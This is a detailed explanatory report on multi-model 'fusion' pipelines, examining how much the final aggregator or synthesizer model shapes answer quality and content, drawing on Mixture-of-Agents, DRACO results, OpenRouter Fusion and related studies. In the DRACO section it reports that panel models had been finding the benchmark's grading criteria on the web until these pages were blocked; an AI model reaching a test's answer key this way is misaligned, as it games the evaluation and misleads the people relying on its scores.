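# Aggregator and synthesizer dominance in multi-model AI systems

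## What is a fusion pipeline, and what does its final model do?

A fusion pipeline sends one question to several language models, collects their answers and returns a single answer made from them. These models form the panel, which can consist of different models from different companies or of repeated calls to one model, known as self-fusion. One more model call then writes or chooses the text that the user reads. Papers and products call the model used for this step an aggregator, a synthesizer, a judge or a chairman. This report uses "final model" for all of these.

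People build fusion pipelines because models have different knowledge and make different mistakes, so several answers together can contain more than any single one. Someone who consults models from three companies this way receives the output of one model that was given the others' answers, though they may expect something like a committee's view. That final model might determine almost everything about the answer, very little, or only some aspects of it, such as the wording but not the facts, or the overall quality but not the political slant.

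### One question, step by step

OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models through one interface, uses a sample question about the strongest arguments for and against carbon taxes in the documentation for its Fusion product. A pipeline might send this question to three models in parallel, without showing any of them the others' answers. Suppose one answer leads with economic efficiency, another focuses on the burden for poorer households, and the third on the risk of factories moving abroad. The software pastes the original question, the three answers, and an instruction for handling them into one prompt. The final model reads this prompt and writes an answer.

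A research design from 2024, Mixture-of-Agents (MoA), repeats the middle step in layers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, define the output of layer i as

yᵢ = ⊕ⱼ₌₁ⁿ [Aᵢ,ⱼ(xᵢ)] + x₁,  with xᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ

Here x₁ is the user's question, and xᵢ is the text that enters layer i. Aᵢ,ⱼ is the j-th of the n models in that layer, and Aᵢ,ⱼ(xᵢ) is its answer to xᵢ. The symbol ⊕ puts the n answers into a prompt template, and the plus sign joins texts end to end, so the original question comes after the answers. In the right-hand equation, the result becomes the next layer's input. The last layer, l, runs only one model, and the user gets its output, Aₗ,₁(xₗ). Both operators only join text, and the method involves no training.

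Each layer after the first receives the original question and the answers from the layer immediately before it, but no earlier answers. In the default set-up, six openly available models answer the question, the same six each write a new answer after reading all of the first ones, and one of them, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, writes the final text from the second set of answers. The final model therefore sees an argument from the first round only if at least one of the six second-round answers includes it.

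The template behind ⊕ is the Aggregate-and-Synthesize prompt. Wang and colleagues use it to tell the model to combine the answers into one high-quality reply that is accurate, comprehensive and well structured, and to judge the answers critically because some may be biased or wrong. The reply "should not simply replicate the given answers". These instructions leave the final model a great deal of discretion. The template numbers the answers without naming the models that wrote them, and it includes no rule for weighing one against another and no instruction to report disagreement. The final model could drop the household-burden argument because it finds it weak, or put it first, and be following the instructions in either case.

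### Why the last model has the opportunity to dominate

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws from that distribution. For a final model that synthesizes, with question q and panel answers a₁ to aₙ, the probability of a whole output y is

p(y | q, a₁, …, aₙ) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, q, a₁, …, aₙ)

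Every factor in the product comes from the final model. The panel's answers appear only to the right of the bar, as text the final model receives as input. A different panel that wrote the same answers would therefore leave the distribution of outputs unchanged. If a panel model was uncertain between two conclusions, the final model receives only the one it wrote down, unless the answer also mentions the uncertainty.

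Fusion can also work by averaging the models' output probabilities, as in a 2024 method by Huang and colleagues that Wang and colleagues cite. Each model then directly influences the choice of words. This method requires access to those probabilities, whereas MoA only needs to send prompts and read replies.

So under synthesis the final model can dominate, but it doesn't have to. The same equation allows two opposite extremes. The final model could ignore the panel, in which case p(y | q, a₁, …, aₙ) equals p(y | q) and the money spent on the panel was wasted. Or it could copy the second answer word for word. Every token would still come from the final model's distribution, but the facts, phrasing and opinions would all be the second panel member's.

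Wang and colleagues' results rule out the first extreme, at least for MoA, because the panel's text clearly changed the final model's output. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions on which an evaluator based on GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 and corrects for length. Qwen1.5-110B-Chat won 43.9% of these comparisons on its own and 61.3% after reading answers from six models. It won only 47.8% after reading a single earlier answer of its own, so a second pass over the question explains little of the gain. Because the models date from 2024 and a model did the grading, the size of the effect is less certain than its existence.

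### Synthesis, selection and voting

Synthesis, where the final model writes a new answer, is one of three ways to turn many answers into one. Another is selection, where the final model outputs a number k to choose one of the n answers, and the user receives answer aₖ unchanged. The final model can't add or soften a claim, but it can still pick the answer it would have written itself every time. The user also loses whatever appeared only in the other answers. For example, if the chosen answer about a carbon tax doesn't mention poor households, the user won't see another answer's argument about them.

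Wang and colleagues compared the MoA pipeline, in which a model writes a new answer, with a ranker, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, that chose one of the panel's answers. The pipeline scored well above the ranker. They infer that the final model does more than pick the best answer. That seems right, though the higher score does not show how much of the new text came from the panel and how much from the final model. PairRanker, an earlier selection system that they discuss, compares candidate answers two at a time to find the best one.

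Voting replaces the final model with a counting rule, which returns the answer that the most panel members gave. ReConcile, a discussion method from 2023, uses weighted voting, so some votes count more than others. Counting works when software can tell that two answers are the same, as with a number or a multiple-choice letter. Three essays on carbon taxes won't match word for word, and if a designer asks a language model to decide which essays give the same answer, the pipeline has a final model again.

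### What it means for the final model to dominate

Testing for final-model dominance requires two experiments. Let M(F, P) be a measured property of the output when F is the final model and P is the panel. The first experiment changes the final model and keeps the panel fixed, which gives the difference between M(F′, P) and M(F, P). The second changes the panel and keeps the final model fixed, which gives the difference between M(F, P′) and M(F, P). If the first difference is reliably larger, the final model dominates that property for those models and questions.

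The property has to be named because M depends on it. For quality, M is a score, such as a win rate, a share of correct answers, or a grade against a list of criteria. Wang and colleagues tested the effect on quality of replacing the final model and of replacing the panel, and found that the final model mattered more. For content, M records which facts and arguments appear in the output and whether they were already in a panel answer. A final model that dominates content adds its own claims, or selects from the panel's claims so distinctively that replacing it changes the substance of the answer more than replacing the panel does.

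Style covers length, layout, tone and characteristic phrases. A researcher can measure it by counting these features or by testing whether a classifier attributes the fused text to the final model. Values are harder to measure because the researcher is trying to detect a disposition, a stable tendency such as caution or a political slant, from answers to moral and political questions, refusal rates and the strength of warnings. A single cautious answer could just as easily come from a cautious panel as from a cautious final model, and only the two swaps, repeated over many questions, can separate these cases.

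The four are defined independently of one another. For example, a final model could rewrite every sentence in its own style and still keep the panel's facts unchanged.

The result also depends on the size of the swap. Replacing the final model is a larger change than replacing one of six panel members, but a smaller one than replacing all six. Swapping a strong final model for a weak one, but one middling panel for another, also biases the comparison toward the final model. Anyone claiming dominance therefore needs to state exactly what changed in the final model and in the panel.

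### Four pipelines in use

OpenRouter released Fusion in June 2026. In the launch post, *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, Thomas describes a panel of models and a judge model, all of which the user can choose, and reports large gains from combining them. The judge compares the panel's answers and sorts them into points of consensus, contradictions, points that only some models covered, insights from a single model, and blind spots that none addressed. The same judge then writes the final answer, according to the product page for OpenRouter's *Fusion*.

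The developer documentation for OpenRouter's *Fusion* specifies more exactly which model writes the final answer. When a developer calls Fusion as if it were a model, the same model judges the answers and writes the final one. By default, this is the latest Claude Opus from Anthropic. When a developer attaches Fusion as a tool to some other model, that model writes the final answer. Newer OpenRouter documentation calls the judge an "analyst" but still says that it compares the answers without merging them.

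Two features of this design give the final model more discretion than the MoA equation suggests. First, OpenRouter describes the writer as working from the analysis, and to the extent that it does, any argument the analysis omits is lost before the writing starts. Second, the model that writes the answer also decides whether to call the panel, unless the developer forces the call with a setting, so a user can send a question to Fusion and receive one model's unaided reply. A developer can check afterwards whether the panel was called, because the response includes an item for any Fusion call that took place and OpenRouter's activity page lists the models that ran.

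vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) describes an open-source counterpart with the same stages for operators who run their own servers. When a panel member fails, the pipeline either reports the error or continues with a partial panel, as the operator chooses.

Perplexity, an AI search company, divides the choices differently in Model Council, where the user picks the three panel models and Perplexity supplies the final model, which writes the summary. LeBigData's *Perplexity lance Model Council* (2026) reproduces the company's announcement of 5 February 2026, which offered three frontier models at once to Max plan subscribers, on the web only. CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem* describes the final model as a separate synthesizer that resolves conflicts where it can and marks where the models still disagree. According to Mint's *Perplexity unveils Model Council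 to compare answers across AI models*, the result is a structured table, and the user can open each model's full answer.

LLM Council is a small program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published for people to run on their own computers. VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy* describes a default panel of four models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Each model answers the question, then evaluates the others' answers, with the names removed, for accuracy and insight. A chairman model, set by default to Google's Gemini 3, then receives the question, the answers and the rankings. Users can change these settings. They can also see nearly all of the process. Analytics Vidhya's *LLM Council* shows screens with each model's answer, the peer rankings and a combined ranking.

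Analytics Vidhya also describes the chairman as selecting the best answer, which would make this a selection system. But Karpathy's own description, quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council*, is that the chairman "produces the final response", which fits synthesis better. The difference matters because writing a response gives the chairman more ways to overrule a ranking than picking one does.

Hermes Agent is an assistant from Nous Research that carries out tasks with software tools. Its final model can use these tools as well as write, and Nous Research's *Mixture of Agents* documentation calls it the "acting model". The panel models, here called references, run first and give advice without using tools. They read only the conversation between user and assistant, not the system prompt (the standing instructions that Hermes gives its model) or the record of tool calls. The software appends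 their advice as private guidance, and the final model answers or starts using tools.

Since July 2026, the references have by default advised once per user turn. If a user asks for a database migration that takes thirty tool calls, the references comment on the plan, and the final model then takes all thirty steps alone, responding to errors that the references never received. Previously, the references ran again at every step, and users can restore that setting at a higher cost. The user chooses both the references and the final model, and the interface can show the references' advice in labelled blocks. Of the four products, this one gives the final model the broadest role, because that model determines both what the system does and what it writes.

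The default settings make dominance hard to measure from the outside. Claude Opus is on Fusion's default panel and also judges it. Gemini 3 has both roles in LLM Council, as Qwen1.5-110B-Chat does in MoA. When a Fusion answer resembles what Opus would have written alone, the resemblance may come from Opus's role as writer or as panel member, and a reader can't tell which from the finished text. Hermes's default preset avoids this overlap by using GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as references and Claude Opus 4.8 as the final model.

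### DRACO, the benchmark behind the Fusion results

OpenRouter tested Fusion on DRACO, a set of 100 research questions in ten domains, including finance, law, medicine and shopping. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (*DRACO*, 2026), working mostly at Perplexity, built the set from users' requests to the company's own research product. They sampled 1,000 difficult queries from September and October 2025, which they identified by a thumbs-down or other signs of user displeasure. Software removed personal details and made the questions more specific, and 26 domain experts helped write the grading criteria.

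Each task has 39.3 criteria on average. About half, 20.5, check facts. Another 8.6 concern breadth and depth of analysis, 5.6 presentation and 4.8 citations. Each criterion i carries a weight wᵢ, which is negative for faults such as unsupported claims. A language model acts as grader and marks every criterion as met or unmet. The score is then

raw score = sum of wᵢ over all criteria marked as met

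normalized score = 100% × raw score ÷ sum of the positive weights, with a floor at 0% and a ceiling at 100%

If a task's positive weights add up to 100, a report that earns 70 points and triggers a 10-point penalty scores 60%. The penalty for dangerous medical advice can be as high as 500 points, enough to cancel all the points a report has earned. Zhong and colleagues also report a pass rate, which is the unweighted share of criteria with the desirable verdict.

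Absolute DRACO scores depend heavily on the grader. Perplexity's best system scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as grader, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhong and colleagues call the rankings stable, which is true of the five dedicated research systems but less so of the plain Claude models they also tested. OpenAI's o3 research system beats Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points under Gemini 3 Pro and loses to it by 9.3 under Sonnet 4.5. DRACO scores from different graders should therefore not go into one table, and a narrow lead under a single grader means little. Perplexity also built the benchmark, and its own product came first.

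DRACO measures quality, with some attention to style through its presentation criteria, but it doesn't test for moral or political leaning. Zhong and colleagues also graded whole systems as black boxes and left the contribution of individual components to later work. A fused system's high DRACO score could therefore come from a good panel, a good final model, or the web searches that both ran. Separating these effects requires runs that change one of them at a time.

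## How much does the quality of the answer depend on the final model?

In Mixture-of-Agents, the final model affected the quality of the answer about twice as much as the panel did. Wang and colleagues ran both of the swaps that a test of dominance needs. In the first, six different models answered each question, and the six took turns as the final model. In the second, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat always wrote last and read six answers from a single model, and the six took turns as that model. The researchers then fitted a straight line to each set of results. Here x is a model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 when it answers alone, and y is the win rate of the pipeline:

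model writes last: y = 0.588x + 29.8

model supplies all six panel answers: y = 0.281x + 46.9

Suppose one model's solo win rate is 10 points higher than another's. The first line predicts that putting the better model last raises the pipeline's win rate by 5.9 points, while the second predicts that using it for all six panel answers raises it by 2.8 points. Using the better model for only one of the six panel answers would probably raise the win rate even less.

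The results behind the lines are more uneven. All figures are win rates in percent, corrected for length.

| Model | Alone | As final model | As the whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-110B-Chat | 43.9 | 61.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 36.6 | 59.3 | 53.3 |
| WizardLM 8x22B | 51.3 | 52.9 | 63.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 30.9 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4 | 45.0 | 60.6 |
| DBRX | not listed | 41.5 | 55.1 |

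Scores varied by 19.8 points when the final model changed and by 10.5 when the panel changed, so the two-to-one ratio doesn't depend on the fitted lines. But the lines predict individual models poorly. The first line predicts 60.0 for WizardLM as a final model, which is 7 points too high, and 51.3 for Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, which is 8 points too low. Both errors are larger than the 5.9 points in the example. With so few models, one unusual result can also change a slope a lot. The evidence that the final model matters more than the panel is therefore stronger than the evidence that it matters twice as much. The finding applies to 2024 models and to quality rather than values, as scored by a grader based on GPT-4.

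The effect also varies with the benchmark. Wang and colleagues built a version of their three-layer pipeline in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the final answer instead of Qwen1.5-110B-Chat. GPT-4o alone scored 13.6 points higher than Qwen on AlpacaEval, so the first line predicts that the swap would add 8 points. It added 0.6, about the size of the variation between repeated runs. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions that includes coding, mathematics and logic puzzles, the same swap raised the score from 77.4% to 90.3%. The final model may matter more on harder questions. Answer length could also explain part of the difference, because the researchers report length-corrected scores only for AlpacaEval. Without that correction, the swap added 18.9 points on AlpacaEval.

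### Good models can be poor final models

WizardLM had the highest solo score in the table and made the best panel, but it gained only 1.6 points from reading six answers before writing its own. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat gained 22.7 points from the same six answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that WizardLM was good at proposing answers but struggled to combine them. They describe Llama 3 as versatile, though it follows WizardLM's pattern, scoring 60.6 as the panel and 45.0 as the final model.

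*Attention-MoA* (Wen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, found a similar gap between final models. It used a panel of five models from 2025 and added a round of criticism. Each model answers, suggests improvements to every answer including its own, and then revises its answer in response to the suggestions it received. A final model merges the revised answers, and from the second layer onward it also merges the result with the output of earlier layers. With all five models on the panel, the AlpacaEval win rate was 91.15% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the merging and 78.33% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. This 12.82-point gap is larger than the 7.75-point gap between the two models' solo win rates.

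Wen and colleagues call Gemini's result surprising because the model did well alone. Its solo win rate was the second highest of the five before correcting for length but fourth after, so the result is less surprising than it seems. They suggest that merging takes different skills from ordinary writing, such as reasoning over long inputs and resolving conflicts. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate either skill.

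The 12.82 points come from the half of Wang and colleagues' experiment that concerns the final model. They include the merging model's influence on the panel as well as the effect of the last step, because in a five-layer run the merging model writes up to nine times and the panel reads its text at the start of each new layer. Wen and colleagues increased the panel from two models to five, which raised the win rate whichever model did the merging. They did not compare different panels of the same size, so there is no figure for the panel to compare with the 12.82.

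In chess, a final model that replies in the wrong format can waste a panel's good suggestions. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had language models play full games using three commands: show the board, list the legal moves or make a move. A model that keeps replying with anything else loses the game. The researchers also tested players in which a final model read a panel's suggestions at every step. When the panel was three calls to OpenAI's o4-mini at low reasoning effort and the final model was o4-mini at medium effort, the combination played slightly better than medium-effort o4-mini alone. When the low-effort version was the final model, it gave no valid command and instead commented on the quality of the panel's responses. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it was close to MoA's and asked for a refined, comprehensive reply, while the game required a command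 of a few characters.

Kolasani and colleagues also tried the reverse arrangement, with a strong reasoner on the panel and a weaker model writing last. DeepSeek R1 alone scored 32.3% against an opponent that moves at random, where 50% means as many wins as losses, and only 62.4% of its games reached a natural end. The score rose to 62.9%, and every game finished, when DeepSeek R1 shared a panel with two calls to GPT-4.1-mini and a GPT-4.1 model wrote last. (The final model is GPT-4.1-mini in the text but GPT-4.1 in the table.) Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 41.9% to 78.9% in the same arrangement. GPT-4.1 scored only 43.8% alone, and a pipeline made entirely of GPT-4.1-mini finished all its games without winning any. The good moves therefore most likely came from the reasoning model on the panel, while the final model made them readable to the program.

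A pipeline can benefit from a strong panel only if the final model is good enough at combining the panel's answers, and a model's score when answering alone doesn't reliably predict this. Testing candidates in that role, on the kind of question the pipeline will receive, is a better way to choose one.

### OpenRouter's scores on DRACO

OpenRouter's June 2026 results test the reverse swap. Thomas varied the panel and kept Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as the final model in every fused run. Opus 4.8 scored 58.8% on its own.

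| Panel, with Opus 4.8 writing last | Fused score (%) | Best panel member alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 | 69.0 | 65.3 |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3 | 60.0 |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 67.6 | 60.0 |
| Opus 4.8, run twice | 65.5 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7 | 60.3 |

Every fused run beat the best member of its panel. In the last row, Opus wasn't on the panel. It wrote from the research of three cheaper models and scored 5.9 points more than it did with its own research. The panel matters too. Even with the same model writing last, scores differed by 4.3 points between the weakest and strongest panels.

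None of these runs changed the final model while keeping the panel the same, so they can't show whether the final model's effect is larger or smaller than 4.3 points. OpenRouter sells Fusion, and its post gives no margins of error. The two scores involving Fable 5 cover 93 of the 100 tasks because the model's content filters blocked the other seven, so they are not quite comparable with the other rows.

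TrustedRouter's *New SOTA* (2026), a post from a service with its own fusion product, claims 70.6 on DRACO for a panel of frontier models. Opus was the final model there as well.

An earlier OpenRouter post, *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026), comes closer to a swap of the final model. It reported in May that the same three cheaper models scored 63.8% when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the final answer. The June figure with Opus 4.8 in that role is 64.7%. Opus alone scored 15.7 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash alone in June, so a difference of 0.9 points would suggest that the final model hardly matters on this benchmark.

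But other things besides the final model changed between the two posts. DeepSeek V4 Pro's solo score rose from 40.6% to 60.3%, and Kimi K2.6's from 27.3% to 53.7%, while GPT-5.5's and Gemini 3 Flash's barely changed. In June, Thomas also disclosed that panel models had been finding DRACO's grading criteria on the web, and that all the June results came after OpenRouter had blocked those pages. The May post mentions no such block. Because the panel models performed differently and may have had different access to the grading criteria, the 0.9 points don't isolate the final model's effect.

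### How much of the gain comes from synthesis?

Self-fusion raised Opus 4.8's score by 6.7 points, from 58.8% to 65.5%. Replacing one of the two Opus runs with GPT-5.5 raised the gain to 8.8 points. Since 6.7 is 76% of 8.8, about three quarters of the benefit of fusion may come from synthesis and the rest from using different models. Thomas makes the looser claim that "a meaningful chunk" of the gain comes from the synthesis step.

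Self-fusion adds a second research run as well as a final rewrite. Thomas notes that running the same prompt twice leads to different searches and sources. He also suggests, when discussing DeepSeek's good result, that Opus 4.8 would score higher if the benchmark allowed it more tool calls. If he's right, part of the 6.7 points may come from the extra searching in the second run, and a single Opus run with twice the tool-call limit might recover some of them without synthesis.

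Giving Opus 4.8 one of its own reports and asking it to write the final answer from that would separate the two, but OpenRouter's post doesn't include this run. Wang and colleagues ran the equivalent test on AlpacaEval, where rewriting a single answer of its own raised Qwen1.5-110B-Chat's score from 43.9% to 47.8%. The model reached 54.5% with two of its own answers to read and 56.7% with six, compared with 61.3% with the mixed panel.

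Self-fusion with six answers accounts for 12.8 points of the 17.4-point gain, or 74%, almost the same share as in OpenRouter's runs. Rewriting a single answer accounts for 3.9 of those points, or 22% of the total gain. The other 8.9 appear only when the final model has several answers to work from, and they depend on both the extra answers and the model's ability to use them.

AlpacaEval uses ordinary chat instructions and DRACO requires web research, so the 22% doesn't apply directly to DRACO. It does show that self-fusion can produce a large gain even when rewriting produces a small one. The "three quarters" figure is best read as the share of the benefit a user can get without paying for a second company's model.

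### One strong model or a mixed panel?

Mixing several models may not be worth the trouble if one model can provide so much of the gain, and it can even make the answer worse. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) supports this with Self-MoA, a method in which the final model reads several answers from one strong model. Self-MoA beat mixed panels on many popular benchmarks, particularly where the mixed panel's members differed in quality. The paper's explanation is that different models bring a wider range of answers, but including weaker ones lowers the average quality of what the final model reads.

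This appears to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that a panel of six different models did better than six answers from one model. But the model they repeated was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, which was not the best choice. Six answers from WizardLM, with Qwen writing the final answer, scored 63.8%, 2.5 points above the mixed panel. Their data are therefore consistent with Self-MoA when the repeated model is the strongest one available.

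A mixed panel should also help more when its members make different mistakes. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always fail on the same questions, voting gains nothing. Several answers from one model are closer to the second case, because a model that misunderstands a question once will often misunderstand it again.

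Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, used questions with checkable answers to compare repeated answers from the best single model with answers from a group of six models of similar accuracy (74% to 86.5%). The correlation between errors was 0.80 for the repeated answers and 0.42 across the group. With three answers from each, the group was more accurate by an average of 2.7 percentage points, and by 1 to 5 points in each of the 60 ways Chen divided the data. On a set of mathematics problems where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage fell to 2 points and was no longer statistically significant. Chen therefore describes the effect as supported in one setting but "not established".

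When the models were not matched for quality, mixing them did badly. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models and took a majority vote in each. On average, the vote was 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on the harder questions and 2 points less accurate on the easier ones. This supports the warning in Self-MoA, though the result concerns voting, where two weak models can outvote a strong one. A final model that reads all three answers could in principle choose the minority answer.

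OpenRouter's results fit the same pattern as Chen's, though they come from a single comparison by a company with a product to sell. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were close in quality, at 58.8% and 60.0%, and together they scored 2.1 points more than Opus run twice.

Chen also gives an upper limit on the accuracy of any system that returns one of the panel's answers, since it can't be right on questions that every member gets wrong. In a pool of 67 models, every model failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so even a perfect choice among their answers would reach only 94.8%. The best single model reached 83.6%. A final model that writes its own answer isn't subject to this limit, and *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports cases in which such a model assembled a correct solution from attempts that were all wrong. Voting could not have produced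 a correct answer in those cases, so quality depended on the final model.

*When Agents Disagree* (2026) proposes that the conflicting results on mixed panels come from differences in the final step. On this hypothesis, variety in the panel helps only if the final step's ability to recognise the better answers is above some threshold. The paper places the Self-MoA experiments below the threshold and Wang and colleagues' above it, because MoA refines its answers over several rounds. The extra rounds can't be the full explanation, since the mixed panel in Wang and colleagues' comparison beat repeated Qwen answers by 61.3% to 56.7% after a single round of merging.

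The general idea may still be right, and it would affect how to read the panel's slope of 0.281. Wang and colleagues measured that slope with Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, the best of the six final models they tested, writing the final answer. With a weaker final model, a better panel might have improved the answer less.

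## Whose facts and arguments reach the final answer?

Most of the facts and arguments in a fused answer come from the panel, at least in the study that tracks them most closely, where 99% of the required points in the final answers were already in a panel answer. The final model influenced the content mainly by leaving out about half of the points that only one panel member had made.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, tested a pipeline called Standard Council on the 100 DRACO questions. The panel consisted of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They answered from memory, without web search. xAI's Grok 4.6 then produced the final answer in two separate calls. In the first call, the analyst stage, Grok read the question and the three answers and wrote notes on their claims, conflicts,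 calculations and sources, with an outline for the final text. In the second, the writer stage, it received only the question and these notes. If X is the question, C₁ to C₃ are the panel's answers, Z is the notes and Y is the final answer, then

Z = A(X, C₁, C₂, C₃) and Y = W(X, Z)

Here A is the analyst call and W is the writer call. A panel member's fact can reach Y only if the analyst includes it in Z or the writer supplies it independently. Karpathy's LLM Council, despite the similar name, gives its chairman the full answers. Wu and colleagues also ran a one-call version, in which Grok read the three answers and wrote the final text directly. They also had Grok answer every question alone.

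### Counting the points that get through

DRACO's grading criteria can also serve as a checklist of content. Of the 3,934 criteria, 3,519 have positive weights, which means that they describe something a good answer should contain, such as a particular figure or comparison. A grading model, DeepSeek Flash, gave each answer a mark from 0 (absent) to 4 (fully present) on every criterion. Wu and colleagues count a criterion as met if the mark is 3 or 4. They then sort the criteria by k, the number of panel answers that met them, and calculate

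Rₖ = (criteria met by exactly k panel answers and by the final answer) ÷ (criteria met by exactly k panel answers)

Each criterion counts once, whatever its weight.

| Panel answers that met the criterion | Number of criteria | Also met by Standard Council | Standard Council (%) | One-call version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,585 | 1,571 | 99.1 | 97.4 |
| 2 | 582 | 499 | 85.7 | 79.6 |
| 1 | 419 | 214 | 51.1 | 43.7 |
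| 0 | 933 | 21 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

If the pipeline had returned one of the three panel answers at random, the expected percentages would be 100, 67, 33 and 0 for criteria met by three, two, one and none of the panel members. Standard Council did better than that on criteria met by one or two members. Its final answers met 2,305 criteria in total, more than the average panel member's 2,113 but fewer than the 2,586 met by the three panel answers taken together.

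The three panel members may not have contributed equally. The table groups criteria by how many answers met them, not by which members wrote those answers. Claude alone scored 70.52 on the study's quality scale and Standard Council scored 70.98, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A final model that copied Claude's answer every time would have scored about the same. But on at least one question, described below, Grok used points that only GPT or only Gemini had made.

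### How much came from the final model itself?

Standard Council met 2,305 criteria, including only 21 (0.9%) that no panel answer had met. Grok could have met many of the others without the panel, so Wu and colleagues compared the fused answers with Grok's own to find out how much the panel added.

Grok scored 50.19 alone, 69.12 in the one-call version and 70.98 as the final model of Standard Council. The one-call version and Grok alone each used a single Grok call, so the 18.9-point difference between them comes mostly from the panel's answers. Standard Council beat Grok alone on 89 of the 100 questions, so its lead wasn't limited to a few questions. A few very bad solo answers could still have widened the average gap, because this study's formula, unlike DRACO's original, allows scores below zero.

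This counts against the view that the final model strongly dominates the content of the answer. If most of the content had come from Grok itself, the fused answers would have scored much closer to 50. But both fused versions scored far above Grok's own level and close to the best panel member's.

A final model that knows more than its panel, or can search the web, could meet more than 2.3% of the 933 criteria that no panel answer met. Grok was the weakest of the four models on this test, behind Gemini at 62.65 and GPT at 64.81, so it was trying to add points that three stronger models had all missed. Wu and colleagues also told Grok not to invent facts, including to fill gaps when writing.

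Replacing the panel can also change whether the correct fact reaches the user. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, 2026) tested the same final model with short answers from two different panels, using 200 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark of factual questions that require several pieces of information. The final model was right 46.5% of the time without a panel, 41.5% with the weaker panel and 62.0% with the stronger one. The stronger panel also had a higher reasoning setting and a higher output limit, so the 20.5-point difference between the panels isn't due only to the choice of models.

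Panel answers can outweigh better evidence. In another experiment, Kim used questions from MultiHopRAG, a benchmark in which each answer depends on several documents. The final model was right 91.0% of the time when it read the source material, 74.7% when it read only the panel's answers, and 80.7% when it read both. Adding the panel's answers to the source material lowered accuracy by 10.3 points. On FRAMES, adding them made almost no difference, with accuracy at 65.6% from the source material alone and 65.7% from both. On both benchmarks, a final model that read only the panel's answers was missing information from the source material.

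One possible reason is that a final model does less work of its own when it has answers to read. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics problems either with four earlier solutions or with none. When all four solutions were wrong, the model wrote an average of 1,737 tokens after reading them, compared with 8,310 when it solved the problem from scratch. Its accuracy was 15.5% with the wrong solutions and 27.7% without them. When at least two solutions were right, reading them raised accuracy from 59.7% to 88.7%.

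These results come from one small model and 60 problems. Solutions to unrelated problems also lowered the model's accuracy, so the wrong answers may be only part of the cause. The comparison does show why a test of fusion should include the final model working alone. In this experiment, the model found more correct answers without the solutions than with them, so a correct fused answer from four wrong solutions is not enough to show skilful recombination.

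### Points that only one model made

The panel's answers together met 302 criteria that Standard Council's final answers didn't. Of these, 205 had been met by only one panel member, 83 by two and 14 by all three. If the same rates applied to the carbon-tax question, an argument about poorer households that only one model raised would have roughly an even chance of reaching the reader.

The final model can influence the answer by leaving points out, without adding anything. Two final models could draw all their facts from the same panel and still leave readers with different impressions, because one kept the arguments for a tax and the other kept the arguments against it. Readers wouldn't notice the missing points unless they read the panel's answers.

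Wu and colleagues didn't test whether final models differ in this way. They used Grok as the only final model, so their data show how many points it dropped but not whether another model would have dropped different ones. They also put GPT's answer first, Gemini's second and Claude's third on every question. If Grok paid more attention to the first or last answer, that would look the same in their data as a preference for what GPT or Claude wrote.

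Grok might keep widely shared points because repetition makes them more persuasive, or because they are obvious points it would have included anyway. An experiment by Kim supports the first explanation, at least for short factual answers. In 197 cases where the panel's answers differed, changing how often an answer appeared changed the final model's accuracy by 8.1 percentage points. Wu and colleagues told Grok that agreement alone doesn't establish truth, but this instruction may not have removed the effect of repetition.

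Dropping a point that only one answer contains can be sensible. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) presents a method that uses the share of answers containing a piece of information as a sign of its reliability. The method aims to reduce false claims while keeping useful details that appear in only some answers. A final model without web access has few other ways to judge a figure that only one panel member gives. On DRACO, however, the expert-reviewed criteria required the 205 dropped points, so leaving them out made the answers less complete, even if Grok had no way to identify which unusual points were worth keeping.

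The one-call version kept even fewer of the single-source points (43.7%). The analyst's notes may not explain the difference, because the two-call version also generated three times as many tokens during fusion, and xAI's service returned two different version labels for Grok during the study. Standard Council led by 1.87 points on all 100 questions, but the one-call version led by 1.69 points on the 68 where both versions ran under the same Grok label. Standard Council's lead therefore comes entirely from the other 32 questions, where it averaged about 9 points more. Wu and colleagues chose this split after seeing the data and can't tell whether the labels mark different models. The drop from shared points to single-source points appears in both versions, so it doesn't depend on the analyst stage.

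### Could grading errors explain the lost points?

Grading errors could make the single-source losses look larger than they are. If the grader wrongly credits one panel member with a point none of them made, the criterion moves from the bottom row of the table to the row above. The final model then appears to have dropped a point it never received.

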